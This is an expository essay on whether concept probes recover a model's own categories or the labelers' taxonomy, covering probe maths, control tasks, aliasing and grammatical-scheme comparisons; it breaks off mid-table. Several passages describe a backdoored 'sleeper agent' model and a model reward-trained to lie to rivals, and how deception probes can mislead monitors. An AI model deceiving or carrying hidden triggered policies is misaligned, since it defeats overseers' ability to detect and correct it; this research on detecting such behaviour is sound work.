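# Do Concept Probes Recover a Model's Own Categories or the Labeler's Taxonomy?

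## What a probe is and what its success could mean

A concept probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict a label that people have chosen. The label might be whether a word is the subject of its sentence, whether a statement is true, or whether an answer is deceptive. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that fitted classifiers to word vectors. Most of the early work that followed looked for linguistic structure in translation systems and language models. Safety researchers later used probes to study truthfulness, deception and harmful intent.

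The concept a probe tests for comes from the people who wrote its labels. When the probe predicts those labels well, researchers commonly conclude that the network has learned the concept. The network may sort its inputs as the labelers do, but it may also sort them differently and still carry enough information for a classifier to predict the labels.

### Activations, layers and the probe itself

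A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer computes updates and adds them to the vector it received. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the step at layer ℓ is:

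h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

Here h(ℓ) is the activation of one token at layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) update transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes inside live AI services, reports that the residual stream has become the standard place to attach a probe. Because each layer adds to the sum, an activation can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

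To train a probe, researchers collect texts, have people or a rule label them, run the texts through the network without changing it, and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a classifier to the saved pairs of activation and label. Logistic regression is a common choice:

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The function σ converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88 and −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores an example by how far its activation lies along that direction.

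*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses an even simpler method. It takes 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples of each concept, with last-token activations of 2,304 numbers. For each layer, the direction is the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The paper uses this method instead of logistic regression on the grounds that such directions have more causal influence on what the model writes.

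Researchers mostly keep probes linear because a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, can combine several pieces of information into a new one. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish a property *encoded in* the activations from one merely *computable from* them. A high score for a complex probe may show only that the property is computable.

### Reading the score

Researchers score a probe by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out examples (those not used to train it) that it labels correctly. Accuracy means little on its own. If nine in ten answers are honest, a classifier that always outputs "honest" reaches 90%. Belinkov gives a hypothetical result of 87.8 and points out that nobody can call it high or low without a comparison. One useful comparison is a probe on a network with random weights, since even random features carry a good deal of information about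 the input.

AUROC instead measures how well a probe ranks examples. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe misses one deceptive answer and flags one honest one, so its accuracy is 60%. A high AUROC doesn't determine where to set the threshold or how many false alarms will result. Both AUROC and accuracy are calculated as if the labels were correct.

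### Where the labels come from

An annotation scheme is the set of categories labelers may use and the rules for applying them. Labelers need rules because ordinary concepts do not settle every case. Even in grammar, linguists disagree about whether "in" or "house" is the head of "in the house".

Deception is an even harder case. Many people would not blame someone who claims to love a gift they dislike. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models, rules out even this white lie. It also counts selective emphasis and technically true but misleading statements as deceptive. But it lets the model decline to share an opinion, and it exempts role-play and persuasive essays that a user has requested, although these may contain many false sentences.

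Omissions are just as hard to label. In the rules it publishes for its models, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a developer who has told the assistant to use only metric units. If a user asks how far away the sun is in miles, the reply "about 150 million kilometers" is true, but OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant doesn't mention why it isn't answering in miles, because the silence misleads the user.

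Suppose two teams of labelers define deception differently. One team marks an answer as deceptive when it contains a statement the speaker believes to be false. The other marks it as deceptive when the speaker is trying to create a false belief that the listener has not agreed to. Both teams will mark an ordinary lie as deceptive and a straightforward answer as honest. They will disagree about a misleading omission, which is deceptive only under the second definition, and about a villain's lines in a requested story, which are deceptive only under a literal reading of the first. If the training set contains only ordinary lies and straightforward answers, the two teams will produce identical labels, and no score on similar data can show which definition the probe has learned, a problem called aliasing.

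### Three readings of success

A probe can score well for at least three reasons. The network may make the same distinction as the labelers, in which case the probe has *recovered* an existing category. The network may lack that distinction, in which case the probe has *constructed* it from other information. Or the activations may support several overlapping ways of sorting the same inputs, and the labels have *selected* one of them.

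The board game Othello provides an unusually clear example. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and capture each other's discs by flipping them. In the original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, only to predict legal next moves from sequences of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then labeled each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes predicted these labels well and linear ones poorly, which suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form.

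In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network with different labels. They labeled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
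| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most likely color for each square gives 61.8%. The new labels suit the network's task better than the old ones. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, a player needs to know only whose disc is whose to find the legal moves. A disc's color follows from its owner and the turn, since "mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. A nonlinear classifier can combine those two facts to produce the color, but a weighted sum of them cannot. The 98.7% is therefore probably a case of construction. Someone who saw only that result would have concluded that the network represents the board by color, when color is only how people picture it.

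Linear probes can recover more than one set of categories from the same OthelloGPT activations, so success with mine, yours and empty does not establish that these are *the* model's categories. Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to find the squares whose discs had just flipped, and it reached an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of about 97 out of 100. A disc can be both mine and newly flipped, and the researcher's choice of labels determines which of these categories a probe recovers.

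Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If representing something just means carrying information about it, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture all at once.

### What would show that a category is the model's own

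Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and add that it need not have a natural human description. A network could therefore have categories that no annotation scheme names. Three kinds of evidence help determine whether the network uses a given human category.

One thing a probe's success could mean is that a category is salient, so that it appears even when nobody has supplied fine-grained labels for it. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, observe that an ordinary supervised probe can track only the categories its makers defined in advance. They gave their probe a coarse yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and looked at how it grouped the positive cases. If it groups people separately from dates, the labels cannot have caused the split. Failure to find a category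 this way is less informative, because a network may use a distinction that does not stand out from the others in its activations.

A probe's success can also mean transfer, where the category holds on cases the labels did not cover. If a deception probe has found a reusable unit, it should work on kinds of deception missing from its training set. Transfer can mislead too. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful hidden policy. The experimenters derived a direction from simple pairs of prompts, for instance a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, yet the direction picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid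 and colleagues attribute this to triggered and untriggered prompts lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the score depends less on the meaning of "dangerous" than it seems to.

The remaining kind of evidence is a causal effect, meaning that changing the category in the activations changes what the network computes afterwards. In amnesic probing, researchers delete the component of an activation h that lies along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and check whether the model's behavior gets worse. In activation patching, they copy the component from one input's activation into another's and check whether the output changes to match. If deletion has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the category, since it may hold the same information elsewhere. Deletion can also damage neighboring concepts.

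Editing OthelloGPT's activations gives strong causal evidence that the network uses its record of the board, but little evidence about whether it records discs as "mine" and "yours" or as black and white. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The older method, which edits activations using the nonlinear black-and-white probe, had already reduced errors to 0.12. Similar results are to be expected, because at any single moment in a game a disc that changes owner also changes color. The case for "mine" and "yours" rests more on the accuracy gap between the linear probes and on the discovery of attention components that attend only to one player's moves.

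Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that misrepresentation of the property be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a closely related list by Harding (2023) and objects to including misrepresentation because it has no diagnostic value. Both lists start from a property somebody has already named, so they are less help in choosing between two properties that nearly always occur together, which is where salience and transfer are most needed.

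### Why it matters to people who rely on probes

Barez and colleagues warn against judging a model's safety from probe results, but they defend probes as detectors, since a filter only has to flag danger, not explain it. That defense is reasonable as long as the cases the probe is used on resemble the labeled ones. Software such as *Undercurrent* now makes it practical to run a probe on every reply of a live service, where nobody controls what users ask or how the model answers.

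Suppose a company installs a probe that scored 0.99 on ordinary lies. If the probe recovered a category close to "trying to mislead", it may also catch the answer in kilometers. If it found only "saying something false", it will let that answer through and may flag fiction. If it constructed its category from incidental features of the training texts, such as an evasive tone, it could miss a lie told confidently. The score would be 0.99 in all three cases, so the company would have to test the probe on misleading omissions, fiction and confident lies to find out which category it detects.

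## Why accuracy cannot show which category a probe has learned

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the network. A flexible enough probe can memorize labels that have nothing to do with what the network computes. Even a simple probe can fit the intended labels by detecting a different category that agrees with them on most examples. Researchers have reasonable defenses against memorization, but an overlapping category is harder to catch because the probe also scores well on new examples. Psychologists who design tests would call this a problem of validity, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applies their term to concept probes.

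### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and there is an exact count of the labelings such a boundary can reproduce. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the count for N points in d dimensions when the boundary passes through the origin:

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

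Each of the N points can go in either of two classes, so there are 2^N labelings. The formula holds wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The result became known as Cover's theorem after a journal version appeared in 1965. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying geometry to Schläfli in the nineteenth century.

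Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose some boundary separates a labeling of N points, and a new point is added. If one of the separating boundaries passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the old labeling extends to two separable ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so of the C(N, d) separable labelings of the original N points, C(N, d−1) extend to two. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly produces the formula.

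Adding a constant b to a probe lets its boundary miss the origin and counts as one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, d is therefore 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labelings that the probe can separate, out of 16. The other two give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. Disc color in OthelloGPT, worked out from owner and turn, is a labeling of this kind.

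Activations in many smaller language models have 768 numbers, so d is 769. A linear probe can reproduce every labeling of 769 examples in general position, and exactly half of all labelings of 1,538. If a researcher labeled 769 sentences by tossing a coin, a probe could reach 100% accuracy on them, so perfect training accuracy on a set of that size is no evidence that the network has the concept.

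Held-out examples expose a probe that has fitted coin-toss labels, since it will do no better than chance on them. But Cover also calculated how loosely a training set can constrain the boundary. He called a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit all the training labels can put it in either class. By his formula, in 768 dimensions, a new point is ambiguous for about 96% of the separable labelings of 1,538 training points, and for about 11% with 7,690 points. These figures are too pessimistic for real concepts, because Cover assumed random labels and real categories cluster together. Still, many different directions can fit one set of labels perfectly and classify a new example differently.

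### What control tasks catch

In language, testing a probe on held-out sentences is only a limited check on memorization, because those sentences share many words with the training set. A probe that has memorized one tag per word will label most words in new sentences correctly without having learned any grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a measure of this called selectivity. In one of the paper's tasks, part-of-speech tagging, the probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word from its activation and memorizing the word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

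They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe also learned nearly all the random ones. Its mistakes suggest that it constructed some categories itself. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected plural endings and proper names separately and then combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do.

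Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang explain this by the probe's reliance on word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. A probe on an untrained network is 96.3% accurate, almost as accurate as on the second layer, but its selectivity is only 20.6.

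Later work has questioned the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, whereas in real tagging it can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. A lookup table is therefore the best solution to the control task, so the task is a poor match for real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains tags by prompting the model, and its accuracy on random tags was 74.5%, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, although the paper's other tests had pointed to high selectivity. The paper concludes that accuracy on random tags may depend on what the activations contain, and so does not measure the probe alone.

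High selectivity is evidence against memorization, but it does not show which of two rival taxonomies a probe has learned. Barez and colleagues read it as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. But a probe that learns a rival taxonomy will also have high selectivity, because the rival is as regular as the intended taxonomy. The probe will do well on the intended labels wherever the two agree and badly on random labels.

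A control can rule out an alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy only if researchers design it to test that explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether position explains its probes' accuracy. The probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Copying activations from early in the reasoning produces the right answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and destroys any finer pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Position therefore cannot explain the whole score, but an untested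 explanation still might.

### When two schemes mostly agree

Suppose that two annotation schemes, A and B, agree on 950 of 1,000 sentences. A researcher trains a probe on scheme A's labels and tests it on a fresh set with the same overlap. The network happens to have category B, and the probe settles on it because B accounts for 95% of the training labels. Here is how that probe would compare with two others on the fresh set:

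| What the probe tracks | Right on 950 agreed items | Right on 50 disputed items | Accuracy under scheme A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme B, perfectly | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Scheme A, with scattered errors | 903 | 47 | 95.0% |
| Whatever the schemes share, with guesses on the rest | 950 | 25 | 97.5% |

The probe for the wrong scheme scores the same as a slightly noisy probe for the right one, and both score lower than a probe that has learned neither scheme fully. If a probe is right on a share p of the items where the schemes agree and a share q of the items where they differ, its accuracy is 0.95p + 0.05q. Moving q from 0 to 1 raises accuracy by only five percentage points, a difference that ordinary errors can hide. On just the items where the schemes differ, the same change raises accuracy from 0% to 100%.

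The researcher has to keep those disputed items out of training. A linear probe in 768 dimensions can fit nearly every labeling of 1,000 points, so it could memorize scheme A's labels for all 50 disputed training items even if the activations contained only scheme B. The test set also has to be large, since 100 sentences would include only about five disputed ones.

Real labels often overlap like this. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe trained to detect the category may be detecting the word instead. Training a separate probe for each candidate and comparing their accuracy does not show which one the original probe detects. In a speech model, the paper's probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in their labels and in how many labels they have, and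 the paper warns against treating the gap as a measure of which property the model encodes more strongly.

Probes on image models show how much of a score can come from overlap. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. All 148 probes fitted their training labels perfectly, roughly as Cover's theorem would predict, since each activation had far more numbers than there were images. The researchers then built a deliberately misaligned probe for each object. For "horse", they collected horse-free images that the standard probe had flagged as horses, and trained a second probe to detect those, using no images of horses in its training data.

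On new images, half with the object and half without, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the misaligned ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sink and toilet. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Some of this similarity comes from the procedure, because the standard probe chose the images that the misaligned probe learned from. The accuracy is harder to explain this way. A probe trained only on things that resemble or accompany horses keeps about three quarters of the standard probe's advantage over guessing.

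The choice of images matters even when the label stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one scene classifier using two labeled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons they assigned concepts to, 60 received very different concepts from the two collections. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also derived a direction for each of 32 concepts from each collection. The directions predicted their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.

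Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the collections' different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Nearly perpendicular directions can still rank most images alike if the features they respond to usually occur together, so the low similarity does not prove that the two probes detect different categories. But it does mean that a probe's good score on a familiar word does not determine its direction.

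### Perfect aliasing

In the example with 1,000 sentences, disputed items were scarce. Sometimes the training data contain none, which Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls perfect aliasing. Jayabahu studied it in a game with a secret bit. The system prompt gives the model the bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes on every trial. If the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the trial has these four labels:

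| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The answer the model gives, converted back to a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

On ally trials, truth and action are always equal, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either one. The same problem affects any truth probe trained only on situations where the model should be honest. If the probe then scores below chance on situations that call for deception, it may have learned action instead of truth, so the score doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

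That conclusion does not follow, and the proof needs only the labels. Training on ally trials with truth labels and training on them with action labels use identical data, so they produce the same probe and the same scores. On rival trials, action is always the opposite of truth. Swapping the labels turns every positive into a negative, so each positive-negative pair that ranked correctly for truth now ranks incorrectly for action, and the reverse. Ties count as half either way. Therefore, on rival trials:

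AUROC for action = 1 − AUROC for truth

Suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs ranks correctly for truth, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The AUROC for action is 0.75, because the prescribed answer on a rival trial is the opposite of the true bit. A truth probe that scores far below chance on these trials is therefore a good probe for the prescribed answer.

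Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, to play the game, and the trained model answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with truth labels on both, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit. The ally-only probe had learned something closer to the prescribed answer, or perhaps to the answer the model was about to give. These are hard to tell apart because this model almost never departs from the prescription.

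Aliased labels do not determine which of the categories a probe learns. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. One was a version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. When Jayabahu trained the same base model with a different step size and batch size, it learned to always answer rivals falsely, and its ally-only probe scored 0.056.

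The same ambiguity appears when only the prompt changes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different instructions for dealing with rivals, trained an ally-only probe under one of them, and applied it unchanged to the other fourteen. This frozen probe's AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while those of probes refitted for each instruction ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted and frozen probes both labeled every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986. Their accuracy on allies could not have shown which would do better on rivals. Freezing a probe does not always prevent such failures, though. When Jayabahu took directions from mixed training and applied them to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit, their AUROC fell as low as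 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

Mixed training used 700 examples and ally-only training about half as many. Jayabahu did not compare the two with equal numbers, so some of the improvement from mixed training may come from the extra data. But too little data would normally pull a score toward 0.5, so it hardly explains a score of 0.006.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the answer, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that varied from trial to trial. The mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models learned to deceive reliably in that version. All the evidence comes from one family of games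 with one-letter answers. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested, so the direction had little effect on the model's behavior. Mixed training also requires labeled examples of deception, which a company may not have for a model it has never caught deceiving anyone.

### Whether there has to be one answer

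Researchers can use rival trials to tell whether a probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer, but there may be no comparable trials for other pairs of categories. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns the three criteria for representation mentioned earlier (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into practical tests on activations.

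A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. For the use criterion, Harding requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, leaves probes for other properties nearly unchanged, and worsens the output in the expected way. For example, an edit that obscures whether a subject is singular or plural should make the model less certain whether to output "is" or "are". If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else. The test for misrepresentation is whether correcting the activation improves the output. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Changing that word's category to noun in the activations should then make the model rate the sentence as more acceptable. Control tasks help choose plausible probes, assuming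 the rest of the network does not read its own activations by memorization.

The requirement to leave other properties unchanged is hard to meet when taxonomies compete. If schemes A and B agree on 95% of items, an edit that weakens A will usually weaken B too. Harding mentions running the experiment on inputs where the two properties differ. If researchers cannot control for one property while they edit the other, she concedes that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of the two the activations represent, and that her criteria do little to resolve such cases.

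*Representation in large language models* objects that these criteria tie representation to a single task, whereas a claim about what a model represents should help explain its behavior across many. This matters for overlapping schemes because categories that coincide on one task can separate on another. For example, truth and the prescribed answer coincide as long as the model talks only to allies. A network could also use scheme A's distinction for one task and scheme B's for another. The question of which scheme is the network's own would then have a definite answer for each task but no single answer overall.

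Calling a category indeterminate requires more than showing that the available labels fail to settle it. A researcher also needs to search for inputs on which the schemes disagree, and show that neither the activations nor the network's behavior on those inputs favors one scheme. Jayabahu's ally trials, for example, could not separate truth from the prescribed answer, but a researcher could separate them by adding rival trials.

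## The same sentences probed under two grammatical schemes

Researchers can measure how much a probe's score depends on its labels by keeping the sentences and the network fixed and changing only the annotation scheme. Grammar suits this test because linguists have published large collections of annotated sentences, called treebanks, in two competing schemes. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) probed two language models this way in 13 languages. The probes scored a few points higher on average with one scheme, and the paper describes this as a preference by the models. But the two schemes also produce trees of different shapes, and the probe may work better on one shape.

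### Two trees for one sentence

In a dependency tree, every word in a sentence except one, the root, has a single parent, which is the word it modifies or completes. In "the red car", "car" is the parent of both "the" and "red". A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, and a tree's height is the depth of its deepest word. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

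Universal Dependencies (UD) treats content words, such as nouns and verbs, as the parents of function words, such as auxiliaries and prepositions. Finnish often uses a case ending where English uses a preposition, so linking content words directly produces similar trees in both languages. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) instead treats most function words as parents.

Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018) designed the second scheme, SUD. In *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, they object that UD flattens sentences and reduces the differences between languages that linguists want to study. They take the head of a phrase to be the word that determines where the phrase can occur. "Mary slept" is grammatical and "to Mary slept" is not, so the head of "to Mary" must be "to", not "Mary". By the same test, "has" is the head of "has chosen". They don't apply the test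 everywhere. "Boy" and "the boy" also occur in different places, but SUD follows UD in making the noun the head.

Here are the two analyses of "The dog has chased the cat from the room":

| Word | Parent in UD | Depth in UD | Parent in SUD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 2 | dog | 2 |
| dog | chased | 1 | has | 1 |
| has | chased | 1 | none (root) | 0 |
| chased | none (root) | 0 | has | 1 |
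| the | cat | 2 | cat | 3 |
| cat | chased | 1 | chased | 2 |
| from | room | 2 | chased | 2 |
| the | room | 2 | room | 4 |
| room | chased | 1 | from | 3 |

"Chased" and "room" are one link apart in UD and two in SUD, which connects them through "from". "Room" is at depth 1 in UD and 3 in SUD, and the SUD tree is twice as tall. These numbers are based on treating "from the room" as an argument of "chased", a phrase that belongs with that particular verb. If it were a looser modifier, SUD would attach it to the auxiliary, and "chased" and "room" would be three links apart.

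Only four of the nine words have the same parent in both trees. If we ignore which end of a link is the parent, the trees share six of their eight links.

UD and SUD trees also carry nearly the same information. Gerdes and colleagues wrote rules that convert each scheme into the other, and the SUD documentation describes the conversion as almost lossless. A higher score for UD therefore shows at most that the activations are arranged more like UD trees than SUD trees, not that the network has learned a grammatical fact that SUD leaves out.

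### How the structural probe works

The probes described so far give each activation a score for one label. A tree involves every pair of words in the sentence, so Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe that predicts distances. It learns a matrix B, which turns each word's activation h into a new vector Bh. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their new vectors:

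predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to make the following total as small as possible, where n is the number of words in a sentence:

sum over sentences of (1/n²) × sum over word pairs of | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating the total. Researchers train a separate probe in the same way on the true depths. It predicts each word's depth as ‖Dhᵢ‖², where D is its own matrix.

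Hewitt and Manning found that squared lengths worked better than plain ones but left the reason open. Part of the reason is geometric, an explanation that White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) credit to Reif and colleagues in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*. Suppose each link in the UD tree above has its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. Suppose also that "chased" is at the origin, and every other word is one unit along the axis of each link between it and "chased". The path from "from" to "cat" has three links, so their positions differ by one unit on three axes, and the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Similarly, a word's squared distance from the origin is its depth in the tree.

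Plain distances cannot reproduce this tree. "Chased" has four neighbors, all one link from it and two links from one another. Two points at distance 1 from a center and distance 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and four points cannot all be opposite each other.

Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. On English news text, the probe placed 82.5% of links correctly with BERT-large, a 2018 Google model. It placed 59.8% correctly with a version of ELMo whose recurrent layer had random weights, and linking each word to the next got 48.9% right. Increasing B beyond 64 or 128 rows did not improve the results, so the probe needed only a small part of the activation space.

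Their labels followed an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies, which makes prepositions parents, as SUD does, and auxiliaries dependents, as UD does. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the same work, shows the effect in the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". There, "was" is one link from "chef" and four links from "store", by way of "chef", "ran" and "to". In UD, "was" would depend on a later word and be two links from "chef".

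Hewitt and Manning suggest in a footnote that predicting distances helps avoid "somewhat arbitrary decisions" about prepositions and auxiliaries, since the overall structure stays roughly the same whichever choice is made. The six shared links in the example sentence partly support this. But most uses of a parse require knowing which word is the parent, and the schemes disagree about that far more often.

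Kulmizev and colleagues combined the distance and depth probes to give each link a direction. They made the word with the smallest predicted depth the root, allowed links only from a shallower word to a deeper one, and used a standard algorithm to find the tree with the smallest total distance. Since these links can't form loops, each word's parent is the nearest of the shallower words. In the example, "from" and "room" are neighbors in both trees. If the depth probe gives "room" 1.1 and "from" 1.9, "room" can be the parent of "from", as in UD. If the depths are reversed, only the SUD link is possible.

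They scored these trees by unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words with the correct parent.

### The results in 13 languages

The two models were multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and ELMo, which had a separate, smaller model for each language. Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes on each layer of both models, using UD treebanks for one set of probes and the same treebanks converted to SUD for the other. They also trained probes on a weighted average of all the layers, learning the weights together with the probe.

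From BERT's layer 3 onward, probes scored higher on average with UD. The largest difference in a single layer was 3 UAS points, in layer 7, and the difference in the weighted average was 4 points. The weighted averages differed significantly between the schemes for both BERT and ELMo. In BERT's layers 7 and 8, where the probes were generally most accurate, scores were at least 10 points higher with UD in Italian and Japanese.

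Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish went the other way in some layers, mainly the first four and last two of BERT. In layers 7 and 8 the SUD advantage was small in Basque and Turkish and almost gone in Finnish. The paper's conclusion counts only Basque as closer to SUD overall. The nine languages that the conclusion names had these properties:

| Language | Adpositions, % of words | Average height, UD | Average height, SUD | Better fit overall |
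|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD |
| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | UD |
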